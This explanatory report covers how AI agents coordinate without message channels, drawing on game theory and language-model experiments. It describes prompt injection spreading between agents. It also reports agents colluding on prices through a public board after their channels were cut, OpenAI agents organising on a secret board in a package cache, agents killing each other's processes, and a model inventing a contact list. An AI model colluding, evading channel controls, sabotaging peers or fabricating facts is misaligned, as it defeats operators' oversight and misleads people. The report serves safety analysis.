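# Coordination without messages among AI agents when communication is a security risk

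## Why AI agents might have to coordinate without messages

An AI agent is a large language model combined with software that carries out its actions. The model plans a step, the software runs it (a command, a web search, an edit to a file), the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, treats this loop as the difference between an agent and a model that answers a single prompt. Self-driving cars run the same kind of loop for one narrow job. Agents that work together usually send each other messages, which have become a security problem because they can spread an attack from one agent to the next and let agents coordinate in ways their operators never wanted. This has led to interest in agents that coordinate without messages, by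 following shared rules or by interpreting a situation in the same way.

A multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. In coding work, one agent, the orchestrator, often splits a job, hands the parts to worker agents and collects the results. Other systems have no orchestrator. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that each received the same prompt, a virtual machine and access to a shared forum. They searched fifteen open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed one another's finds. The forum is a message channel, meaning a tool built for agents to send each other content while they work. Agents can also pass things to each other through a shared folder, but it isn't a message channel because nobody built it for that purpose. Reid and colleagues, who consulted firms in mid-2026, found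 that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding. Agents working for different employees mostly encountered each other through documents, calendars and code that their users shared.

### What the messages are for

Many of the messages agents send each other are about who does what. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) had pairs of coding agents each add a different feature to separate copies of the same program, then merged the results. Messages took up to a fifth of the agents' steps and were divided about equally among plans, questions and status updates. In some successful runs, one agent proposed a split of the roles, claimed particular files and line ranges, or described two complete options and let its partner choose.

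Agents also use messages to share findings. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which five copies of one model had to predict the same eight hidden mathematical functions. Each copy had a small budget of test points and access to a shared message board that nobody told it to use. Agents posted data, asked for other agents' data and committed to parts of a plan. In one run, copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon held back their test points until a first round of screening had shown where to look.

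Messages can also settle conflicts. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling any of them about the others. The agents locked each other's accounts and killed each other's processes. In the runs that ended well, they worked out that their instructions conflicted and agreed to a truce, often through commit messages or text files. Nearly all runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 ended that way, while most runs with two older models ended by force or were never settled.

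Writers on the subject often assume that coordination among agents depends on messages. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) calls communication the primary mechanism through which agents coordinate. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) makes a stronger claim: "Without communication, agents cannot cooperate, debate, nor coordinate their actions."

When Khatua and colleagues took the messaging tool away from pairs of agents, the pairs' success rate did not change by a statistically significant amount. Messages did reduce clashes between edits. Pairs that started with a plan had clashing edits in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for pairs that did not. But two agents could agree on which lines each would edit and still write incompatible code because they had not discussed what it should do. The models were from late 2025, and pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet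 4.5 finished only about a quarter of the tasks, so there was little good coordination for messages to support.

Some newer models clearly do gain from the board. In the function-fitting experiment, Argon's average score rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained about 0.11 and 0.10, and the other ten models gained little or nothing. The two experiments shouldn't be read as a single trend, because the tasks changed along with the models, and messages are obviously useful for pooling data.

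When each agent holds part of the evidence, a rule written beforehand cannot replace messages, because it cannot contain a fact that one agent discovers during the work. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) finds that such teams can fail because the message format loses information, the sender leaves out what matters, or the receiver misuses what arrives. Agents often fail to pool what they know even when they can exchange messages. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, with the facts divided so that those every agent held pointed to the worse one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the better option about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17 to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

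### The case for closing the channel

Operators might close or narrow the channel between agents to prevent infection and collusion. Language models take in instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the model that reads them may obey. This attack is called prompt injection. If the model belongs to a team, its next message can pass the instructions to other agents. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to receivers that treat a message from another agent as trusted reasoning by default. Even without an outside attacker, agents can collude by using the channel to arrange something their operators would forbid, such as a price floor among competing sellers. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*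 (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently found one another on a secret message board and organised themselves.

Closing the channel has drawbacks, and so does training agents to use it well. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to serve under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents in that incident. The habit of deferring that makes an agent a good team member may also make it quick to join a group it should have stayed out of.

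### Two maintenance agents

For example, two maintenance agents, A and B, might each steer a repair robot in the same plant without being able to message each other. In the meeting version of this example, the robots have to lift a heavy part together, so both must drive to the same loading bay. The plant has several bays, and any of them will do. In the repair version, a pump is leaking and a conveyor has jammed. Each repair needs one robot, so if both go to the pump, the conveyor stays jammed.

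Both versions are coordination games, in which agents do well only if their separate choices fit together. The agents need to make the same choice to meet but different choices to handle the repairs, so a habit that helps in one version can cause failure in the other.

Copies of the same model have a strong habit of this sort. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment on the same game-building project, 18 of them created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop", though nobody had asked them to match. This could help in the meeting version, but two agents drawn at random from the 30 would both be among the 18 only about 35% of the time (18/30 × 17/29). In the repair version, similar reasoning is a problem because the agents need symmetry breaking, which means getting agents in identical positions to take different actions or roles.

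### Four substitutes for a message

The plant's owner could settle everything in advance with a written rule, which is an instruction on how to coordinate that all agents receive before they start. Examples are "meet at bay 1" and "A takes the job nearest the gate, B takes the other". A rule for the repair version has to mention something that differs between the agents, such as a name or a number, since two copies that both read "fix the pump first" will both fix the pump first. Dividing the work in advance can be effective when it splits cleanly. Anthropic compared its 45-agent forum with independent agents that were each assigned a section of code to search from the outset, and inside the core sections the two methods cost about the same per flaw found. The forum group also found many flaws in places where nobody had thought to send the independent agents.

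A written rule is one way to establish a convention. Each agent follows a convention because it expects the others to, even though other patterns of behaviour would also work. For example, drivers in Britain keep left because everyone else there does, but keeping right would work equally well. Conventions can also develop through repeated encounters without anyone designing them, in which case they hold only for agents that have learned them.

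If A and B have neither a rule nor a history, they may still have a focal point, an option that independent agents tend to pick because it stands out to all of them. Suppose one of the loading bays is the main entrance and the rest are identical side doors. A can choose the main entrance, guessing that it will stand out to B too. This depends on both agents noticing the same features and ranking them alike, which is more likely for two copies of one model than for agents from different companies. In the repair version, a focal point does harm if it draws both robots to the same machine. It helps only if it suggests how to divide the jobs, such as each robot taking the machine nearest it, and the robots happen to be in different places.

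A third possibility is for the robots to observe each other. B sees A rolling towards the pump and turns to the conveyor. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, contrasts well-defined messages with this kind of implicit communication. It cites an experiment in which language-model agents aligned their numerical strategies over repeated rounds just by seeing each other's choices. But observation takes time, and one robot has to move first. If both set off for the pump, notice each other and turn round together, they are no closer to coordinating.

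Finally, A can leave a trace for B in a shared medium, which is anything several agents can read and change. Coordination through such traces is called stigmergy, a word from the study of termite nests. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) gives a general account with four parts: an agent, a medium, a trace, and a rule that links the trace to later action. In the plant, the medium could be a job list, the trace could be A's tick beside "pump", and the rule could be "skip any job with a tick". Unlike observation, this works even when the two agents are never in the same place at the same time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the media that language-model agents already use this way, including shared documents, code repositories and task queues.

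Real systems mix these methods. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude write a compiler with no messaging tool and no orchestrator. A written rule told each agent to claim a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. This combination of a rule and a trace solved the repair version of the problem while there were many separate faults to fix. Then the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, which is effectively one giant task, and they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. It is not clear that more traces would have helped. Carlini changed the test program to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with an existing compiler and only the rest with Claude's compiler. The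 agents could then work on different bugs again.

### No message channel and no communication

These substitutes differ in what information passes between the agents once they are running. A written rule is set before the start, and a focal point depends on things both agents could already see or had already learned, so B learns nothing from either about what A has found out since. B can learn this by observing A or the traces A leaves, so agents that rely on these methods are still communicating, even without a message channel. Reid and colleagues therefore count reading and writing a shared file system as a link between agents, just as they count a message.

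Two cases show how easily people overlook shared storage as a way for agents to communicate. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared data store but described it to each as its own scratch space and never mentioned the other agents. Two of the agents each held half of a calculation, and they completed it only through the store. Abrahamsson et al. also note that the OpenAI agents' secret board was a software package cache, which nobody had intended for communication.

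The other case, which Reid and colleagues recount, comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. An OpenAI model invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude model in the chat to look it up. The Claude model created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. As a result, four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find.

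Every coordination method involves some trade-off between letting agents share useful information and keeping out an attacker's instructions. If A finds bay 1 flooded but A and B have only their rule, B will drive there anyway because A has no way to warn it. For the same reason, an attacker who takes over A cannot send instructions to B. If B can read A's notes, it can learn about the flood, but the attacker's instructions can also reach it. The risk also depends on how much information a channel can carry. B learns very little from seeing A beside the pump, whereas a text file can hold a page of instructions. Limiting that capacity protects better against infection than against collusion, because a seller that wants to keep prices high may need to convey only a number. Anthropic's pricing agents kept matching each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board after they had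 lost every direct channel.

So the evidence has to answer two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether agents can still coordinate without messages, which can be tested by comparing how often their choices fit together with the channel open and with it closed. The second is whether closing the channel removes the risk. That needs a different measure, such as how often a planted instruction still reaches a second agent, or how far prices stay above the competitive level. If two robots meet at the right bay every time without messages, that shows they can coordinate, but it doesn't show what a compromised A could still do to B.

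## What game theory says can be coordinated without messages

Game theory studies situations in which the result of an agent's choice depends on what other agents choose. The branch that deals with coordination games gives exact limits on how often agents can succeed in them without messages. Those limits depend on what the agents share before they start.

### Focal points and conventions

The economist Thomas Schelling described focal points in 1960, using the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each looks for a place so obvious that the other will be sure it is obvious to both. Schelling tried similar puzzles on informal samples of people. Asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 of 42 people said heads. A focal point has to be unique as well as noticeable. For example, on a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house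 all met, while the four who chose a crossroads went to four different ones.

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis built on this work to explain how people can keep to a pattern of behaviour without ever agreeing to it. Suppose a telephone call drops and both speakers want to reconnect. They will succeed only if one calls back and the other waits. If the original caller happened to ring back last time, both can follow that precedent, because each expects the other to follow it too. After enough cases, people can follow the pattern without remembering any particular one.

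The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition in full. In a group whose members keep meeting the same situation, a regularity in their behaviour is a convention if:

- everyone follows it;
- everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all follow it, provided that at least all but one do;
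- there is some other regularity, incompatible with this one, that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one did.

These conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. *Convention for One* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy, but argues that a single person can also have conventions, which coordinate past and future selves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tyler Burge denied that people who follow a convention must know that an alternative exists, and Ken Binmore and Richard Moore criticized the common knowledge requirement. These objections matter for software agents, which might follow a pattern from their training without any view about alternatives or about what their partners know.

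An agent must also be confident enough that its partner will conform, and the threshold depends on how harmful a mismatch would be. In one of Lewis's games, two players get 3 each if both choose the first option and 1 each if both choose the second. If the row player chooses the first and the column player the second, both lose 26. The opposite mismatch gives both 0. The row player should choose the first option only if more than 90% sure that the column player will. At exactly 90%, both options have an expected payoff of 0.1 (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 26 for the first, 0.1 × 1 for the second). When a mismatch would do serious harm, a convention that most agents follow may still be too unreliable to act on.

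### How often two agents match

Suppose two agents choose independently from the same list, and each picks option 1 with probability p₁, option 2 with probability p₂, and so on up to option k. The chance that both pick option 1 is p₁², so the chance that they match on something is:

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

Even a fairly weak focal point makes two agents much more likely to match than random choice does. If they choose independently and uniformly among 100 numbers, they match with probability 100 × 0.01², or 1%. If each picks the same particular number half the time, they match on that number with probability 0.5², or 25%. Matches on other numbers add a quarter of a percentage point if both agents spread their remaining choices evenly over the other 99, and 25 points if both put them all on the same one.

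The formula assumes that both agents choose with the same set of probabilities. If B instead picks the options with probabilities q₁, q₂, …, qₖ, the chance of a match becomes p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ. An agent that always picks 1 will match a copy of itself every time, and so will an agent that always picks 50, but the two will never match each other. The training method Other-Play addresses this mismatch between partners' conventions.

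Researchers who have a sample of choices, and don't know the underlying probabilities, can use the coordination index. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, use it to test focal points on models. If n participants each make a choice and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is:

CI = [m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + … + mₖ(mₖ − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

The index is the chance that two different participants, drawn at random, made the same choice. The formula subtracts ones so that it never pairs a participant with themselves. For Schelling's coin puzzle, the index is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41), or about 0.75.

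Aharon and colleagues also multiply the index by the number of options, k, to get a normalised score. Uniform random choice scores 1 on average, and perfect agreement scores k. The coin puzzle scores about 1.5 out of 2. A normalised score means little without the number of options, because 1.5 is a 75% chance of matching with two options but a 1.5% chance with 100.

### When the agents must choose differently

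In the repair version of the plant example, the robots need to split up, so a high coordination index makes success less likely. If each robot independently goes to the pump with probability p and to the conveyor otherwise, they go to the same machine with probability p² + (1 − p)² and split up with probability 2p(1 − p). If each robot chooses the pump 90% of the time, they match 82% of the time and split up 18% of the time. They do best with p = ½, which splits the jobs half the time. Longer reasoning doesn't raise this limit, because any reasoning that leads A to the pump is equally likely to lead B there.

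With n identical agents and n jobs, the best strategy is again for each agent to choose a job uniformly at random. The agents can choose in nⁿ equally likely ways, and n! of these give every job exactly one agent, so the chance of a perfect split is n!/nⁿ. This chance falls quickly, from 50% for two agents to 22% for three, 9.4% for four and less than 0.04% for ten. Four agents still cover 68% of the jobs on average, because a given job goes without an agent only if all four miss it, which has probability (¾)⁴. That might be good enough for searching files, but not for a task in which every part is essential.

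If the owner numbers the agents beforehand and gives them the rule "agent 1 takes job 1, agent 2 takes job 2", they split the jobs every time. Each agent has to know how its number compares with the others. Two robots with serial numbers 4817 and 5230 could follow the rule "the lower number takes the pump", but only if each knows both numbers. Drawing random numbers in private doesn't help, because neither robot can tell whether its own number is lower.

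Lewis shows that a label of this kind turns a problem of acting differently into one of acting alike. The two telephone speakers must act differently if their options are described as calling back and waiting. But if the options are "call back if you made the original call" and "call back if you did not", they succeed by choosing the same one. Numbering the robots does the same for the repair version. The robots still need a convention or a written rule to settle whether number 1 takes the pump or the conveyor, because they could go wrong if they assumed different answers. Precedent can be ambiguous in the same way. If one speaker made yesterday's call and also called back, and the other made today's, the precedent could mean that the same person should call back again or that the original caller should.

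Experiments with language models agree with the arithmetic. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models in single-round games with copies of themselves, without messages. On its scale, 0 is the game-theoretic baseline for players that randomise independently, 1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst. In games that reward players for choosing different actions, several small models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to make the same choice. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute this to the copies having no player number to break the tie. But they queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 on these games. Truly identical agents choosing independently could not get close to that score, so Luna probably used the difference between the two positions.

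If two robots can see each other, each can toss a coin to choose a machine, and toss again whenever both are heading for the same one. They will have chosen different machines within five rounds about 97% of the time (1 − ½⁵). Neither needs a number or a message, but each has to observe what the other did.

### Correlated equilibrium

So far the two agents have wanted the same outcome, but agents with different owners may need to coordinate while preferring different outcomes. The game of chicken is a standard model of this. Suppose A and B meet at a narrow passage, and each can yield or go. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

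| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The game of Chicken has two equilibria without randomising. In one, A goes and B yields, and in the other, B goes and A yields. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which it goes, and without a label to tell them apart or a history of earlier play, neither has a reason to yield.

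The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both agents randomise. If B yields with probability q, A gets 6q + 2(1 − q) on average by yielding and 7q by going. These are equal when q = ⅔, and A then averages 7 × ⅔, or about 4.67, whatever it does. The same holds for B, so both go in one case out of nine (⅓ × ⅓) and get nothing.

Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that players can often do better by linking their choices to a common random signal. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring its part of the signal. In chicken, suppose a device picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both yield, only A yields, or only B yields. It then shows each agent only its own instruction. Each agent's average payoff is (6 + 2 + 7) / 3 = 5, and the agents never collide.

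An agent does better by following its signal, whichever one it sees. An agent that sees "go" can infer that the other has seen "yield", so it gets 7 by going and would get 6 by yielding. An agent that sees "yield" knows that the other is equally likely to yield or go. Yielding gives it (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 on average, and going would give it (7 + 0) / 2 = 3.5. The device could raise the average to 5.25 by telling both agents to yield at the same time in half of the rounds, but an agent that saw "yield" would then do equally well by going.

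Some games need only a simpler device, a signal that all players can see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two diners who want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other and 0 for not meeting. In the mixed equilibrium, where they randomise separately, each gets ⅔ on average. If both follow the same coin toss, they always meet and each gets 1.5 on average. Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf have argued that conventions in general are correlated equilibria like this one, as when drivers at a junction act on the colour of a traffic signal. Computer scientists use the term "social laws" for rules that a designer sets for a whole population of agents.

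Two agents that never exchange messages can replace the coin with a shared seed. A seed is a number from which a program generates a random-looking sequence, and two agents running the same program with the same seed get the same sequence. They also have to keep the same place in it, which they can do by counting rounds or reading a common clock. The diners could then use the next number in the sequence to pick a restaurant. The meeting robots could pick a bay the same way even if none stood out, as long as both listed the bays in the same order.

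A shared seed alone doesn't help in the repair version, because two identical robots that read the same seed will go to the same machine. Each robot also needs its own ID number. They can then use the seed to decide which of them gets the harder job on a given day.

A seed that both agents can read also cannot replace the device in chicken if the agents are self-interested, because each could work out the other's instruction as well as its own. When the sequence called for both to yield, each would see that the other was about to yield and would go instead. Self-interested agents can use a fully visible signal only to choose among the game's Nash equilibria. If they alternate between the two equilibria in which one agent goes and the other yields, each averages 4.5, slightly less than if they randomised separately. To reach 5, they would need somebody they both trust to draw the outcomes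 in advance and give each agent a private list of its own instructions. They would then need no messages while they worked. None of this is necessary if both agents belong to one owner who cares only about the total, because they can both yield every time for a total of 12.

### What only one agent knows

B cannot use anything settled in advance to learn what A discovers during the work. Suppose the plant has eight loading bays, seven of them have flooded, and only A knows which one is dry. If every bay is equally likely to be the dry one and B has observed nothing, B will choose it with probability 1/8. With k equally likely options, the probability is 1/k. Choosing at random, following a convention or using a seed shared with A doesn't improve B's odds, because none of these methods depends on which bay is dry. If some bays are less likely to flood than others, B's best choice is the one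 most likely to be dry.

The limit changes as soon as B can see something that A controls. Suppose B can see whether A's warning light is on. B can plan one response for "on" and another for "off", so it can be right about at most two of the eight bays, which doubles its chance to ¼. In general, if B can distinguish M actions by A, its chance of being right is at most M/k, or 1 if M is larger than k. Three on-or-off signals in a row distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases, which is enough to identify the bay. A could also signal with its route, speed or arrival time, as long as both agents already have a convention for reading them. If A drives to the dry bay in full view, B can follow.

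Actions that carry information in this way work as a channel. The 1/k limit holds for harmful information too, such as which target to attack or what price another seller has just chosen. But agents that already share a harmful plan can carry it out without learning anything new. If two sellers started with the same rule for setting a high price, cutting the channel between them would not remove the rule.

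### Unreliable messages and common knowledge

Operators might leave open a message channel that sometimes fails or that an attacker can block. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, use the coordinated attack problem to show the limits of such a channel. Two generals camp on separate hills. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They start with no plan to attack, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will. The enemy may capture any messenger they send.

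General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. That arrives too, but B doesn't know that it did. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether that message had arrived.

No number of messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack, even if every message gets through. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other must attack even if it did not arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest. Zero messages are not enough either, because B would never have heard of the plan.

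Halpern and Moses explain that an attack is certain to be simultaneous only if the agents have common knowledge of it, and each message that arrives adds only one more level of "A knows that B knows". They prove that when messages can fail, agents gain no common knowledge that they wouldn't have gained with no messages delivered. Two agents that can see the same clock have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, without any messages. Even guaranteed delivery may not be enough. If every message arrives either at once or after a delay of ε seconds, and the sender cannot tell which, each further level of knowledge takes another ε seconds, so the agents never reach common knowledge.

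This result is about certainty, which most tasks don't need. If General A decides to attack anyway and sends ten messengers, each with an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance that B never hears of the plan is one in ten billion. Halpern and Moses accept that coordination with high probability is possible under suitable assumptions about delivery. Two robots don't need common knowledge if missing each other would only waste a few minutes, but it matters much more if one robot lifting alone would drop the load on somebody.

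Designers can give agents that need certainty common knowledge before they start. If both generals in the coordinated attack problem had left headquarters with orders to attack at dawn, and each knew the other had the same orders, neither would have needed a messenger. Halpern and Moses compare the knowledge designers put into a computer before it joins a network to drivers' knowledge of red lights. Licensed drivers all know what a red light means because they belong to the same group.

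How the agents receive a written rule also matters. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, a father tells a group of children that at least one of them has mud on their forehead. When two or more are muddy, every child can already see this, but hearing it together lets them reason about what the others know, and the muddy children eventually work out that they are muddy. Telling each child secretly would not have helped. Similarly, if the plant's owner gives each robot a rule without mentioning that the other has it too, each robot knows the rule but cannot be sure that its partner does. And if the owner sends out a new meeting bay while the robots are already working, over a link that sometimes fails, they are in the generals' position. Either may have missed the update, and no exchange of confirmations will make both certain that they are going to the same place.

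## Experiments on focal points with language models

Game theory doesn't predict which options will stand out to a language model, so researchers have measured this by giving models puzzles like the ones Schelling gave to people. Models are good at choosing the same answer as each other, often better than people are. They are much worse at choosing different answers, at least when the copies have no way to distinguish themselves from one another.

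### Questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions, half from Amsterdam and half from Nottingham. Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues had put these questions to about 50 people for a study published in 2010. One question offers five times of the week, from Monday morning to Saturday night. Each question came with one of three instructions. Under "pick", the participant chose an option. Under "guess", it tried to name the option its partner would choose. Under "coordinate", both partners earned points only if they chose the same option.

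Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orderings of the options. The main analysis covers seven open-weight models, which anyone can download: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen and two of OpenAI's GPT-oss. Aharon and colleagues chose these models because they show their full reasoning, but they are well behind the best models of late 2026.

The table gives average scores on the normalised coordination index, where uniform random choice scores 1. The Llama and Qwen columns each pool the answers from that family's large models.

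| Instruction | Amsterdam: people | Llama | Qwen | Nottingham: people | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People in Nottingham agreed only slightly more than chance when they were just picking, but their score nearly doubled when they tried to match. The Llama models scored 2.21 when just picking and only 2.50 when trying to match, so most of their agreement came from similar habits rather than from thinking about a partner.

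Those habits differ between model families. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, people clearly beat them in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate". (The paper's text also puts people ahead of the separate families there, which doesn't match the Llama scores in the table.) *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal test of newer models, paired reasoning models from five companies on 75 short prompts. A model earned one point for each other model that gave exactly the same answer. The best, GPT-5, averaged 1.84 points out of 4. The models did well on concrete prompts, such as naming a European capital (Paris), and worse on open-ended ones.

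### Why people sometimes do better

People did better than the models when one option had an obvious everyday meaning. Most people chose Saturday night when asked to match on a time of the week, while the models split between two answers. When the options were champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, people overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33 out of 5, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

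A high score among models doesn't mean that they would match a person. One question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida. When a prompt encouraged the models to choose whatever was most different from the rest, nearly all of them chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. Their score was 2.86, almost the same as the human score of 2.88, but a model choosing Ontario would not match a person choosing Florida. When Aharon and colleagues combined answers from people and GPT-oss-120B, the "coordinate" score was lower than for people alone, by 0.87 in Nottingham and 0.54 in Amsterdam.

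A "culture" prompt reduced this gap. It described the model as being from Nottingham or Amsterdam and its partner as a human from the same city, and it asked the model to choose what the two of them would like to do or have. The loss from mixing people with GPT-oss-120B fell to 0.49 in Nottingham and 0.09 in Amsterdam. The models also matched each other more often. Qwen's "coordinate" score in Amsterdam rose from 1.92 to 2.80, and the score on the time-of-the-week question reached 4.74. The prompt did not help on the Florida question. But the ordinary prompt had described the partner as another language model, so the culture prompt changed both the partner and the setting, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

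Raising GPT-oss's reasoning setting from low to medium or high brought no clear gain in score and sometimes lowered it. After long arguments, the model often chose the first option on the list, even though the order was random. With the culture prompt and high reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year, which is a sound reason but one the partner would have to think of too.

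Other models also rely on order. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reproduces the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a game with two equally good options, Alpha and Beta. The model chose Alpha because it came first in the alphabet and in the description. Alpha is a sensible focal point as long as both agents read the same description.

### When interests partly conflict

In the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, both partners want the same thing. Aharon and colleagues also used a game called the Bargaining Table, in which the players' interests only partly align. Two players each have a square on a 9 × 9 board, which also holds several discs of different values. Without exchanging messages, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, for example because both claim it, both lose 20% of its value.

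The natural focal point is to give each disc to the nearer player, much as each maintenance robot could take the machine nearest it.

GPT-oss played against recorded choices from university students and behaved much like a simple program that followed the nearest-player rule. Together, the model and a student earned about 61 points, while two students earned 51. The program and a student earned 66 or 76, depending on which seat the program took. Two players who each claimed everything would lose 20.8 points apiece, which implies that the discs were worth 104 in all.

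Moving from the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-oss to the 120-billion-parameter version mostly benefited the model's student partner, whose average payoff rose from 18.8 to 32.0, while the model's own stayed at about 28.5. More reasoning again made no difference. The students' choices were fixed in advance, so they could not learn to exploit the model's cooperative habits by claiming more.

Models differ far more in how cooperative they are than in how well they coordinate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Their coordination scores all fell between 0.62 and 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Many of these games ran for several rounds and showed players the earlier moves, so the coordination scores reflect observation as well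 as focal points.

### Copies of one model in single-round games

Sinishaw and colleagues removed that history. They ran about 53,000 single-round games and told each agent that its counterparts were running the same model. Two of the thirteen models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, were hosted by large companies. The other eleven were open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

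Their score compares the players' total payoff (a) with the total in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium (N), the best possible total (O), and the worst possible total (W).

score = (a − N) / (O − N) if a is at least N

score = (a − N) / (N − W) if a is less than N

Suppose two players want to match but prefer different options. Matching gives one of them 3 and the other 2, and a mismatch gives both nothing. In the mixed equilibrium each averages 1.2, so their combined payoff, N, is 2.4. If they always match, their total is 5 and they score 1. If they never match, they score −1. If they match half the time, their total is 2.5 and they score only 0.04.

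Two copies of a model with the same fixed habit always match, so a score of 1 is not very impressive in a game that rewards matching. Games that reward other behaviour are more informative, and the two hosted models did well in them. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. Luna scored 0.86 to 1.00 in four types and 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three.

The open-weight models were much less consistent. Gemma 3 12B did well in games that reward matching, but was one of the models that scored below −0.5 when players had to choose differently. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones, and it made little difference whether players had two actions or ten. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in games like the example above, where players want to match but prefer different options. Each copy probably chose its own favourite, because the copies had different positions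 but no convention about whose preference should win.

Sinishaw and colleagues also set two teams of two or three interchangeable agents against each other. With two actions, the best open-weight models still beat the baseline in some games. DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.59 in a game that gives a reward only if each team has enough members choosing a given action. With three actions, its score in that game fell to 0.21, and most models scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that each extra action multiplies the ways teammates could divide, which makes their choices harder to predict. They left the two hosted models out of the team games because of the cost, so the experiment doesn't show whether stronger models would also do much worse with three actions.

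The experiment also had no comparison group of agents that didn't know they faced a copy, so it can't show that this knowledge helped. Other evidence suggests it may not. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that telling models they faced an identical copy changed their written reasoning a good deal but had little effect on outcomes. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that telling models this made coordination worse in the Cat and Dog game.

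### Matching and splitting in the same experiment

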